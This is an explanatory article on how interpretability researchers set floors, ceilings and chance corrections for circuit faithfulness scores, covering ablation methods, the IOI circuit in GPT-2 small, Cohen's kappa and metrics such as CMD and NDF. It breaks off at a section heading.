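# Choosing baselines and chance corrections for faithfulness scores in mechanistic interpretability

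## What faithfulness scores measure and why they need reference points

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. An explanation might state that 26 parts of a network do a certain job and that the rest hardly matter for it. To test this claim, researchers overwrite the parts that the explanation leaves out, run the network again and measure how much of the original behaviour survives. The result is a faithfulness score. It depends on the explanation and on two reference points that researchers have to choose, the measurements that count as zero and one.

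### A model, a task and a circuit

Most of this work concerns transformer language models. These models take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for being the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. These components all read from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, where the nodes are components and the edges are the paths from one component's output to another's input.

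The most studied example is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, which appears twice in the prompt.

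Wang and colleagues measured the model's behaviour with the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability, and zero means that it gives both names the same probability. The average was 3.56 over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, and the model ranked the right name first on 99.3% of them. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

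A circuit is a subset of the model's components or connections proposed as the part that produces a given behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit is still a standard test case. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) used it to check whether the measured effect of one head still holds after another head has changed.

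### Ways of intervening

Ablation replaces an internal signal with an uninformative one, such as zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. Researchers ablate everything outside a circuit to see what the circuit does alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the attention heads outside their circuit with their average output over prompts that had the same templates but three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar of the sentence but removed the information about which name was repeated.

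In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves its internal activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the prompts differ only in which of two people is the indirect object, a change in the output suggests that the patched components carry that information.

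An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a base input, which the model processes, and a source input, which supplies the replacement values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an arithmetic example. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Replacing that carry with the zero carry from 30 + 47 changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If the network also outputs 32 after the matching activations are swapped, the two agree on that test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests on which they agree.

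A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that represents a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from those features. The rebuilding is imperfect, so a common test measures how much worse the model's predictions become when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

### The normalized score

Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their IOI circuit and found that the average logit difference fell by 0.46, from the full model's 3.56 to about 3.10. They reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, which is 3.10 divided by 3.56. This ratio implicitly sets the floor, the point at which nothing has been explained, at a logit difference of zero, where the model favors neither Mary nor John. But GPT-2 small would not necessarily have a logit difference of zero once its components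 were removed.

Writing the floor out makes the choice visible. Let m be the raw value measured for the explanation, f the floor and c the ceiling. Then the normalized score is

S = (m − f) / (c − f)

and S is 0 when m equals the floor and 1 when m equals the ceiling. Mueller and colleagues take the intact model's logit difference as c. For f they take the logit difference of the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, normalize in the same way. Patching experiments have their own version. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measures recovery with the run on the corrupted prompt as floor and the run on the clean prompt as ceiling, and cuts off any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

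Without such a cut-off, S can fall outside that range. An ablated model sometimes outperforms the intact one because some of the removed components made the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has attention heads that do this by lowering the logit of the name they attend to.

The units of m do not matter, since adding a constant to m, f and c, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, leaves S unchanged. The distance between floor and ceiling matters a great deal. Rearranging the formula gives

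1 − S = (c − m) / (c − f)

so the score's shortfall from 1 is the missing performance as a share of the available range. A gap of 0.46 logits costs 0.13 when the range is 3.56 and 0.46 when the range is 1. A floor close to the ceiling magnifies small differences between circuits, and it magnifies sampling noise along with them.

An empty-circuit floor also makes the scale depend on the ablation method, because changing the method can change both m and f. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes in ablation often shifted the scores of published circuits considerably. They concluded that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

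### The same formula in statistics

Statisticians arrived at this formula long before, while measuring how well two people agree. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. Some of that would have happened anyway: one calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, and two people labelling at random at those rates would agree about 52% of the time. The corrected figure is

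(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

which is Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction of this sort. Put the observed agreement in the place of m, the expected agreement in the place of f and perfect agreement in the place of c, and this is the normalized score. The rearranged form carries over too. The obstetricians disagree on 15% of the traces, which is 0.31 times the disagreement that chance would produce, and 1 − 0.31 gives 0.69 again.

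Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, treat kappa as one member of a family. Any measure of similarity can replace the observed agreement, and its expected value under a null model replaces the floor. A null model is a stated account of how unrelated answers would arise. They stress that it has to suit the context, and the obstetricians' example shows why. If "unrelated" means two people tossing fair coins, the expected agreement is 50% and the corrected figure rises to 0.70. The change is tiny because both obstetricians use the two labels fairly evenly, but it can be larger in other cases.

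Zero raw agreement is a poor floor for an agreement score, because if two people always give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, each one's answers can be predicted from the other's. The floor f in interpretability serves the same purpose, though researchers usually get it by running a damaged network rather than by calculating a probability. When we set f, we assume what a worthless explanation would have scored. If we use the empty circuit, we assume that a worthless explanation keeps no components, whereas if we use a logit difference of zero, we assume that it can't tell the two names apart.

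### What a floor lets a score answer

People want to know different things about a circuit, and no single floor serves them all.

If the question is whether the circuit can do the task, the floor should be the performance of a system that cannot, which for IOI means a logit difference of zero, or 50% accuracy between the two names. The 87% figure measures this ability. Higher scores are better, even above 1.

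A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of circuits with those of the full model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. With mean ablation and an empty-circuit floor, the 26-head IOI circuit had a normalized score of 0.956. It matched GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of the model's errors. Because the choice was between two names, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of those errors. These correct answers make the circuit a worse account of GPT-2 small, even though they make it better at the task.

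For this purpose, the floor should be the agreement that something unrelated to the model's inner workings would reach, which is very high on IOI. The rule "give the name that occurs once" would have agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.3% of the original prompts. A score above 1 is also a defect here, because it means the circuit overshoots the model. Under mean ablation, circuits from an automated method called Edge Pruning scored 1.486, the highest of the four kinds that Zhang and colleagues compared on IOI, but reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors. Circuits from another method, EAP-IG, scored 0.987 and reproduced 41.7%, though they were about 25 times larger.

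Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for both of these aims, and split the measure in two. They compute S at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and the line S = 1 grows with any departure from the model, so its best value is 0.

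A circuit may beat an empty one merely by containing more of the model, so that comparison cannot show whether it does better than an arbitrary circuit of the same size. Mueller and colleagues therefore also built random circuits by giving every edge a random importance score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, these circuits had a distance from the model of 0.75, against 0.03 for a version of EAP-IG. They also tested information flow routes, a method that picks edges by the similarity of signals without intervening on the model. On IOI in the larger model Llama-3.1 8B, its distance was 0.83, against 0.74 for random circuits. On a scale where random circuits score 0 and a distance of 0 scores 1, the method scores −0.12. The negative score shows that it did worse than random selection, which the distance of 0.83 alone would not show.

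The same raw measurement can give quite different scores under these floors. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. With a floor of zero, the circuit scores 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87, which is the fraction of the full model's logit difference that it recovers. Suppose that random sets of 26 heads had an average logit difference of 2.0 (an invented figure). With that average as the floor, the circuit would score (3.10 − 2.0) / (3.56 − 2.0), or 0.71, which is the fraction of the full model's improvement over random sets that it recovers.

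### When normalization changes a ranking

If two circuits A and B share a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling is the higher of the two, then

S(A) − S(B) = (m(A) − m(B)) / (c − f)

and the sign of the difference depends only on the raw values. On one task, normalization can stretch or shrink the gaps between circuits, but it cannot reorder them. Averaging over circuit sizes is equally safe, as long as the floor and ceiling stay fixed. This covers the area under the faithfulness curve, which organizers also used to score entries in a 2025 competition, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

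When scores are averaged over several tasks, dividing each task's score by its range, c − f, gives the task a weight of 1 / (c − f), so tasks with a narrow range count for more. In an invented example with two methods and two tasks, the intact model reaches a logit difference of 4 on task 1 and 2 on task 2.

| Scoring | Method A (task 1, task 2, average) | Method B (task 1, task 2, average) | Higher average |
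|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit difference | 3.6, 1.4, 2.50 | 3.0, 1.8, 2.40 | A |
| Normalized, floor 0 on both tasks | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.90, 0.825 | B |
| Normalized, floor 0 on task 1 and −2 on task 2 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.875 | 0.75, 0.95, 0.85 | A |

The two methods are the same in every row, but normalizing reverses the order of their averages, and a lower floor on task 2 restores the original order. A floor of −2 is plausible because an ablated model can rank the wrong answer above the right one if the replacement signals come from prompts where that wrong answer was correct.

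Rankings on a single task are reliable only if the circuits share a floor, and often they don't. Zhang and colleagues measured a separate empty circuit for each kind of graph and each kind of ablation, so a circuit made of heads and a circuit made of edges may have different floors even on the same prompts. Kappa's floor depends on how often the circuit and the model each give each answer, so two circuits that agree with the model equally often can receive different kappas.

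## Choosing the floor for a circuit score

Researchers use at least six floors for circuit scores, and most depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. In the formulas below, m is still the circuit's raw value, c is the intact model's value, and f is the floor.

### The floors in use

Wang and colleagues subtracted no floor, so their 87% is m / c, with f = 0. Zero means no preference between the two names, whichever ablation researchers choose. But a floor of zero only works for metrics where zero is neutral, such as a difference between two answers. If the metric is accuracy among three answers, random guessing already gets 33%.

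Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the paper that introduced EAP-IG, take the floor from a corrupted prompt. This is a slightly altered version of the original, or clean, prompt that should lead to a different output. Writing b for the model's performance on clean prompts and b′ for its performance on corrupted ones, their score is

S = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

To measure m, they run the model on the clean prompt and overwrite every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit has no edges, this gives the same result as running the model on the corrupted prompt. So b′ is also the value of the empty circuit under this form of resample ablation, and a circuit that scores zero behaves like the full model run on the corrupted prompt.

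The model's behavior on the wrong prompt varies by task. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves Mary and John about equally likely, so b′ is close to zero. For subject-verb agreement, they change "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet", and the model switches from "are" to "is". Their metric on that task is the probability of verbs that agree with the original subject minus the probability of verbs that don't, so b′ is negative.

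They normalized scores to compare six tasks with different metrics, and looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. If the corrupted prompt only removes the model's preference, a circuit needs 0.85 of the original difference to reach that threshold. If the prompt fully reverses the preference, so that b′ = −b, 0.70 is enough, because (0.70 + 1) / 2 = 0.85.

Mueller and colleagues define their metric m as the logit of the right answer to the original prompt minus the logit of the right answer to the corrupted one, and they use patching to push the model towards the opposite answer. They note that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to give the right name a higher logit than a random one. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, use the same kind of floor for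 models that process both images and text, and count the smallest circuit that scores over 80% as sufficient for a task. If patching fully reverses the logit difference at the floor, such a circuit could have as little as 60% of the intact model's logit difference.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) sets f to the value of the empty circuit under mean ablation, with a separate average for each position in the text. The paper describes this value as the model's "prior" performance, meaning its performance given information about the task but not about the specific input. In subject-verb agreement, the averages still indicate that a verb comes next, but if the data contain as many singular as plural subjects, they don't indicate which form is correct. The score therefore credits a circuit for choosing the verb's form but not for predicting that a verb comes next.

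Arora and colleagues use this floor for circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They also ablate the circuit while keeping everything else, and normalize that result with the same floor and ceiling. Ideally, the circuit scores 1 and the remainder scores 0. Reporting both scores gives some protection against a floor that is too low, because lowering the floor raises both, which makes the circuit look more faithful but less complete.

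Zero ablation gives a different empty circuit, a network whose components all output zero. A score of zero then means that the circuit does no better than this network, which may still favor one answer for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments but calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. Wang and colleagues had avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, and because it gave them noisy results. Zero ablation is also a common floor for sparse autoencoders.

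Other researchers compare entire output distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the model's, and it is 0 when they are identical. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, converts it into a score:

S = 1 − KL / KL_cut

Here KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut, so the empty circuit scores 0. This is the usual formula with m = KL, c = 0 and f = KL_cut. Khadka cuts edges by patching in values from a corrupted prompt, so KL_cut measures how much the model's output changes between the original and corrupted prompts. A circuit with a divergence of 0.2 scores 0.90 if KL_cut is 2 and 0.95 if it is 4. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the score cannot exceed 1, and a circuit that overshoots the model scores below 1.

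### Optimal ablation

All the ablations described so far can damage the model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Deletion removes information about the prompt, which is the purpose of ablation. Spoofing occurs when the replacement values give the remaining components false information. For instance, if the current prompt is about Mary and John, and an attention head's output is replaced with its output from a prompt about Alice, the model may behave as though Alice were in the current prompt. The replacement may also conflict with signals about Mary and John and put later components into states that never occurred in training.

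To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component A with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the intact model's output for prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its output when A has the fixed value a, and L is a loss that grows as the two outputs diverge. The average is over the task's prompts. There is no exact solution for the constant, so gradient descent improves it, starting from the mean.

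They prove that no other total ablation, meaning one whose replacement values are independent of the prompt, has a lower average loss. If an ablation draws its replacement values at random, its expected loss is the average of the losses from the individual values, and an average is never below its smallest member. Zeros, means and values from randomly drawn prompts all count as total ablations. Values from a matched corrupted prompt don't, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and can leak information about it.

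For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the component's output with zeros, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with its output on a randomly drawn prompt. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from zeros, means and random prompts to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than those replacements do.

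They report losses instead of normalized scores, but the method also yields a floor. An empty circuit with jointly trained constants gives the best output the network can produce without any information about the prompt. This floor is demanding because a circuit scores above zero only if it beats that fixed guess. If one answer is common in the data, training can make the constants favor it, which raises the floor and may raise the circuit's raw value too. Optimal ablation also doesn't guarantee that a circuit gives the same answers as the model. Zhang and colleagues trained constants for each circuit to minimize the KL divergence, and large gaps in agreement remained on IOI.

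### How far the floor moves a score

With m and c fixed, differentiating the normalized score with respect to the floor gives

dS/df = [−(c − f) + (m − f)] / (c − f)² = (m − c) / (c − f)²

Lowering the floor raises the score if the circuit falls short of the model, because m − c is then negative, and brings the score down towards 1 if the circuit overshoots. The derivative equals −(1 − S) / (c − f), so the floor matters most for circuits with scores far from 1 and for tasks where c − f is small.

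Suppose that the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5. The table gives the scores of three circuits under three floors.

| Floor | Circuit at 3.0 | Circuit at 1.0 | Circuit at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.40 |

Moving from the lowest floor to the highest reduces the score of the good circuit, at 3.0, by 0.13 and the score of the circuit at 1.0 from 0.64 to 0. An 85% threshold would require a logit difference of 2.45 with the lowest floor, 2.98 with a floor of zero and 3.13 with a floor of 1, so the circuit at 3.0 passes with the first two floors and fails with the third.

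All three floors could occur. Patching from prompts in which the two names have swapped roles gives a floor of −3.5 if the model's preference fully reverses. A floor of 1 arises if the ablated model still leans towards the right name. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts might have this effect because every such prompt repeats a name, and the average preserves the signal that a name has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues removed that signal by averaging over prompts with three different names.

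With a floor of −3.5, a circuit with no preference between the names scores 0.50. There is an argument for this score, since the circuit had to cancel out signals that favored the wrong name. But many readers will assume that a circuit no better than guessing scores 0.

If a paper reports its floor and ceiling, readers can convert its scores to another floor f′:

1 − S′ = (1 − S) × (c − f) / (c − f′)

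Moving the floor from −3.5 to 0 halves the range from 7 to 3.5 and so doubles the good circuit's shortfall from 0.07 to 0.14.

A circuit score becomes useless when its floor is almost as high as its ceiling. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the empty circuit performed almost as well as the full model on one variant of a task about colored boxes. To measure the noise in each score, the researchers drew two random resamples of the same test set, computed the circuit's score on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. They then took the 95th percentile of the differences between the paired scores. The median across task variants was 5.6 percentage points, but the figure for the colored-boxes variant was about 122 points, wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1.

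### Changing the ablation changes the measurement

The conversion formula assumes that m stays the same. This assumption holds if researchers only change the scale of existing results, for example by subtracting a corrupted-prompt value. It fails if they switch from mean to resample ablation, because that changes both m and any empty-circuit floor.

Changing the ablation method can shift the logit differences of both the circuit and the empty circuit, and the two shifts can cancel out in the normalized score. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3.0 under mean ablation, where the empty circuit has 0 and the intact model has 3.5. Its score is 3.0 / 3.5 = 0.86. Under patching from prompts with swapped names, the circuit's logit difference falls to 2.5 and the empty circuit's to −3.5, so the score is still (2.5 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.86.

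A published score can also drop sharply when the ablation method changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for docstring completion, where a model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The search for these circuits used values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. An accuracy of zero is a failure under any choice of floor. The 26-head IOI circuit shows a smaller drop, from 0.96 under one type of ablation to 0.64 under another.

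Miller and colleagues had already studied this sensitivity in 2024. They reviewed seven earlier studies, no two of which had used the same method. The studies differed in what they ablated, what replacement values they used and whether they intervened at every position in the text. Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit. They divided by the intact model's logit difference and subtracted no floor, so most of the changes they found are changes in m alone.

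Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections (edges) between heads but had tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between two retained heads intact, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. When they ablated edges at only the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score was well above 100%.

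Replacing averages with values from single prompts lowered the scores. The difference was statistically significant for heads (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. With the same circuit and ablation, prompts that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") scored consistently higher than prompts that name the indirect object first. Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average.

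Another of their cases shows that the floor depends on the ablation method. In the Sports Players task, Pythia 2.8B has to predict whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating every component gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Replacing every component's values with those from a prompt about another athlete gave 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport. A researcher who subtracts an empty-circuit floor would therefore subtract about a third under mean ablation and nothing under the replacement method.

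Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform, so different ablations can have different correct circuits. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. One edge in this network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out.

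For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the study takes that behavior as given. For mean ablation, the averages must come from prompts that also call for a name, because averages over unrelated text would remove the information that a name comes next. "Mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description unless researchers state which prompts they averaged over.

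High scores are not a good reason to choose an ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that patching made good scores much easier to reach but led to circuits that looked unsatisfying on inspection. The paper used mean ablation instead, which gave more complete circuits.

Li and Janson make a different case for their method, optimal ablation, based on comparisons between circuits. At 1,000 edges, their best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under randomly drawn prompts. They also compared the hand-built IOI circuit with circuits from an automated search. Under the three older ablations, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less divergence than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal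 size had only 29% less. On Greater-Than, a task about completing a year, the reductions were 70–84% under the older ablations and 42% under optimal ablation. Li and Janson count these smaller gaps in favor of optimal ablation because the hand-built circuits rest on a careful study of the mechanism. But this comparison supports optimal ablation only if those circuits are nearly right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

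### Ranking circuits of equal size

Scoring all circuits on a task against the same floor cannot change their ranking, but changing the ablation can. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads people to choose the worse of two circuits. The researchers used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronyms) and ten small semi-synthetic models whose circuits are known in advance. They edited each reference circuit by replacing some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of the circuit, with the same number from elsewhere in the model, so every version had the same size.

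Each circuit's faithfulness score is its KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts, using resample, mean or zero ablation. Its behavior score is the share of its answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact model's, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, the behavior score instead counts valid completions, meaning end years later than the start year. The behavioral test always uses resample ablation, with values from three other prompts for each test prompt. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behavior score. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

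| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the score under zero ablation was no better for choosing a circuit than a coin toss, which would misrank about half of the pairs. The misranked choices there lost an average of 25.5 percentage points in behavior. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its edited versions. The score misranked 3.9% of those pairs under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation.

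Circuits from automated searches had similar ranking errors. On the four tasks with published circuits, resample ablation misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. For EAP-IG, the rate rose from 24.4% to 46.2% under mean ablation. Normalization caused none of these errors, because the KL scores had no floor and adding one for each task would leave every pair in the same order.

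Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still take input from the rest of the model, and replacing that input changes what they compute. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals, only at connections outside the circuits. For each pair they tried up to 50 sets of connections. A set counted as a repair only if it reversed the wrong preference on both the validation prompts and the held-out ones. They found repairs for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resample ablation.

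Those repairs are stronger evidence when they restore fewer connections. Restoring 80% of the eligible groups of connections turns both circuits into something close to the intact model, so a reversal then is weak evidence about the original ranking. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the excluded inputs to a single component, was enough to reverse the ranking. That is good evidence that the replaced signals caused those errors. It doesn't provide a better score, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

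### Is the behavioral yardstick neutral?

The test that decides which circuit is better uses resample ablation, so if replaced signals distort the faithfulness score, they can distort this test as well. The test also favors resample ablation in the comparison, since a score and a test that use the same intervention tend to agree. If Geng and colleagues had measured behavior under mean ablation, the error rates would probably have been lower for mean ablation and higher for resample ablation. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero and resample ablation rank circuits very differently, but it doesn't by itself show that resample ablation is right.

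The errors under resample ablation are harder to dismiss because the measure favors that method, though many of them are small. Among the edited circuits for the four published tasks, the median loss was 1 percentage point, or about one prompt in a hundred. Of the 2,879 misrankings, 333 (12%) involved a loss of 5 points or more, compared with 65% under zero ablation. Small misrankings can arise by chance, or because KL divergence and matching answers measure different things. A slight shift in probability can change the answer when the top choices are close, while a larger shift elsewhere can leave it unchanged.

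Results from known circuits independently support the measure. The ten known circuits matched their models on 97% to 100% of answers, and the published IOI circuit matched on 99%. Replacing 75% of the IOI circuit reduced the average match to 48%. The evidence is weaker on the docstring task, where the published circuit matched only 34% of answers and several automated methods did better.

The semi-synthetic models also allow a check that depends less on the yardstick. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the known circuit and its edited versions, with an average loss of 61 points. The known circuit matched the model on 99.89% of answers, so the large losses must come from pairs in which the score preferred an edited version to a circuit that was correct by construction. A defender of zero ablation could still argue, by analogy with Miller and colleagues'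 compiled network, that the known circuit leaves out constant signals it depends on. Whether the score or the circuit is at fault depends on whether those signals belong in the explanation. Any yardstick needs some replacement values, because a circuit cannot run until someone decides what its missing inputs should be.

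## Choosing the ceiling and averaging over prompts

Most researchers set the ceiling c to the intact model's value, because that model is what the explanation has to account for. The alternative, perfect performance on the task, suits questions about what a circuit can do but is a poor standard for explanations of how a particular model works. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B correctly answered 59% of the harder questions in ARC, a set of four-option school science questions. With perfect accuracy as the ceiling and guessing (25%) as the floor, the intact model, or an exact copy of it, would score only (0.59 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

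### How circuits score above one

With the intact model as the ceiling, a circuit can score above 1 by dropping components that work against the right answer. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects of components add up, and that GPT-2 small's 3.56 on IOI is the sum of 4.5 from helpful components and −0.94 from opposing ones. With a floor of zero, a circuit that keeps helpful components contributing 4.2 and drops all the opposing ones scores 4.2 / 3.56 = 1.18. This circuit does the task better than the model but leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

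How often this happens depends partly on the search method. Most methods give each edge a signed importance score, positive if the edge supports the right answer. Keeping the edges with the highest signed scores leaves out the opposing ones, while keeping those with the largest absolute scores, as Hanna and colleagues do, retains strong edges of both kinds. Mueller and colleagues point out that some studies mix the two aims, for example by searching for edges with a strong effect in either direction and then scoring the circuit on performance alone.

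A score below zero means the circuit did worse than the floor. If the floor comes from a corrupted prompt, the circuit did worse on the clean prompt than the whole model did on the corrupted one.

### Reward, clamp or penalize

The simplest response to a score above 1 is to leave it alone, so that overshooting the model earns extra credit. The two measures of Mueller and colleagues differ on this point. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards overshooting, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalizes it. If S(k) is the normalized score of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, then

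CPR = ∫₀¹ S(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − S(k)| dk

A score of 1.2 adds more to CPR than a score of 1 does, but it adds the same amount to CMD as a score of 0.8. The choice between the two metrics affects how methods compare. Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to prune while keeping the output close to the intact model's, was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR.

Both measures depend mostly on large circuits. Applying the trapezoidal rule to the ten circuit sizes gives 85% of the weight to circuits with at least a fifth of the edges, and about 1.4% to circuits with at most a hundredth. If all of a method's circuits scored 0 except the complete model, which always scores 1, its CMD would be 0.749, almost the same as the 0.75 for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small. Information flow routes had a CMD above 0.749 on IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, so at least one of their circuits must have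 scored below 0 or above 2.

Another response is to clamp each score to the range from 0 to 1, as Asiaee does for patching experiments. A circuit that overshoots the model then gets the same score as one that matches it perfectly.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, penalize deviations in both directions but cap the penalty. They look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, and score them with Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

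NDF = 1 − min( |(c − m) / (c − f)|, 1 ) = 1 − min( |1 − S|, 1 )

Here f is the model's value on a corrupted version of the question. NDF equals 1 minus the quantity inside the CMD integral, with that quantity capped at 1. It is 1 when the circuit matches the model and 0 when the gap between them is at least the distance from floor to ceiling.

The table shows three of their circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for marketing questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark. Each raw value is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with a request to pick the most likely answer. All the columns except the clamped score come from Wu and Barez's paper.

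| Question | Intact model (c) | Corrupted prompt (f) | Circuit (m) | Normalized score | Clamped score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 | 0 |

On question 1, the circuit favors the right answer and the model slightly favors the wrong ones, yet the clamped score is perfect. On question 2, the model does better without the question than with it, so the range c − f is negative, and a score above 1 means that the circuit does worse than the model. Clamping hides this as well. NDF uses only the absolute value of the range, so its meaning stays the same when the range is negative.

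Wu and Barez also tested whether a circuit's NDF predicts how useful it is for reducing gender bias. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the pronoun that fits a gender stereotype, and built ten circuits for each. Switching off the gender-related features found in the circuit with the highest NDF reduced the model's bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the circuit with the lowest. This is good evidence that NDF separates better circuits from worse ones, but the experiment did not include plain or clamped scores, so it doesn't show whether NDF does this better than they do.

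### When the model's own effect is close to zero

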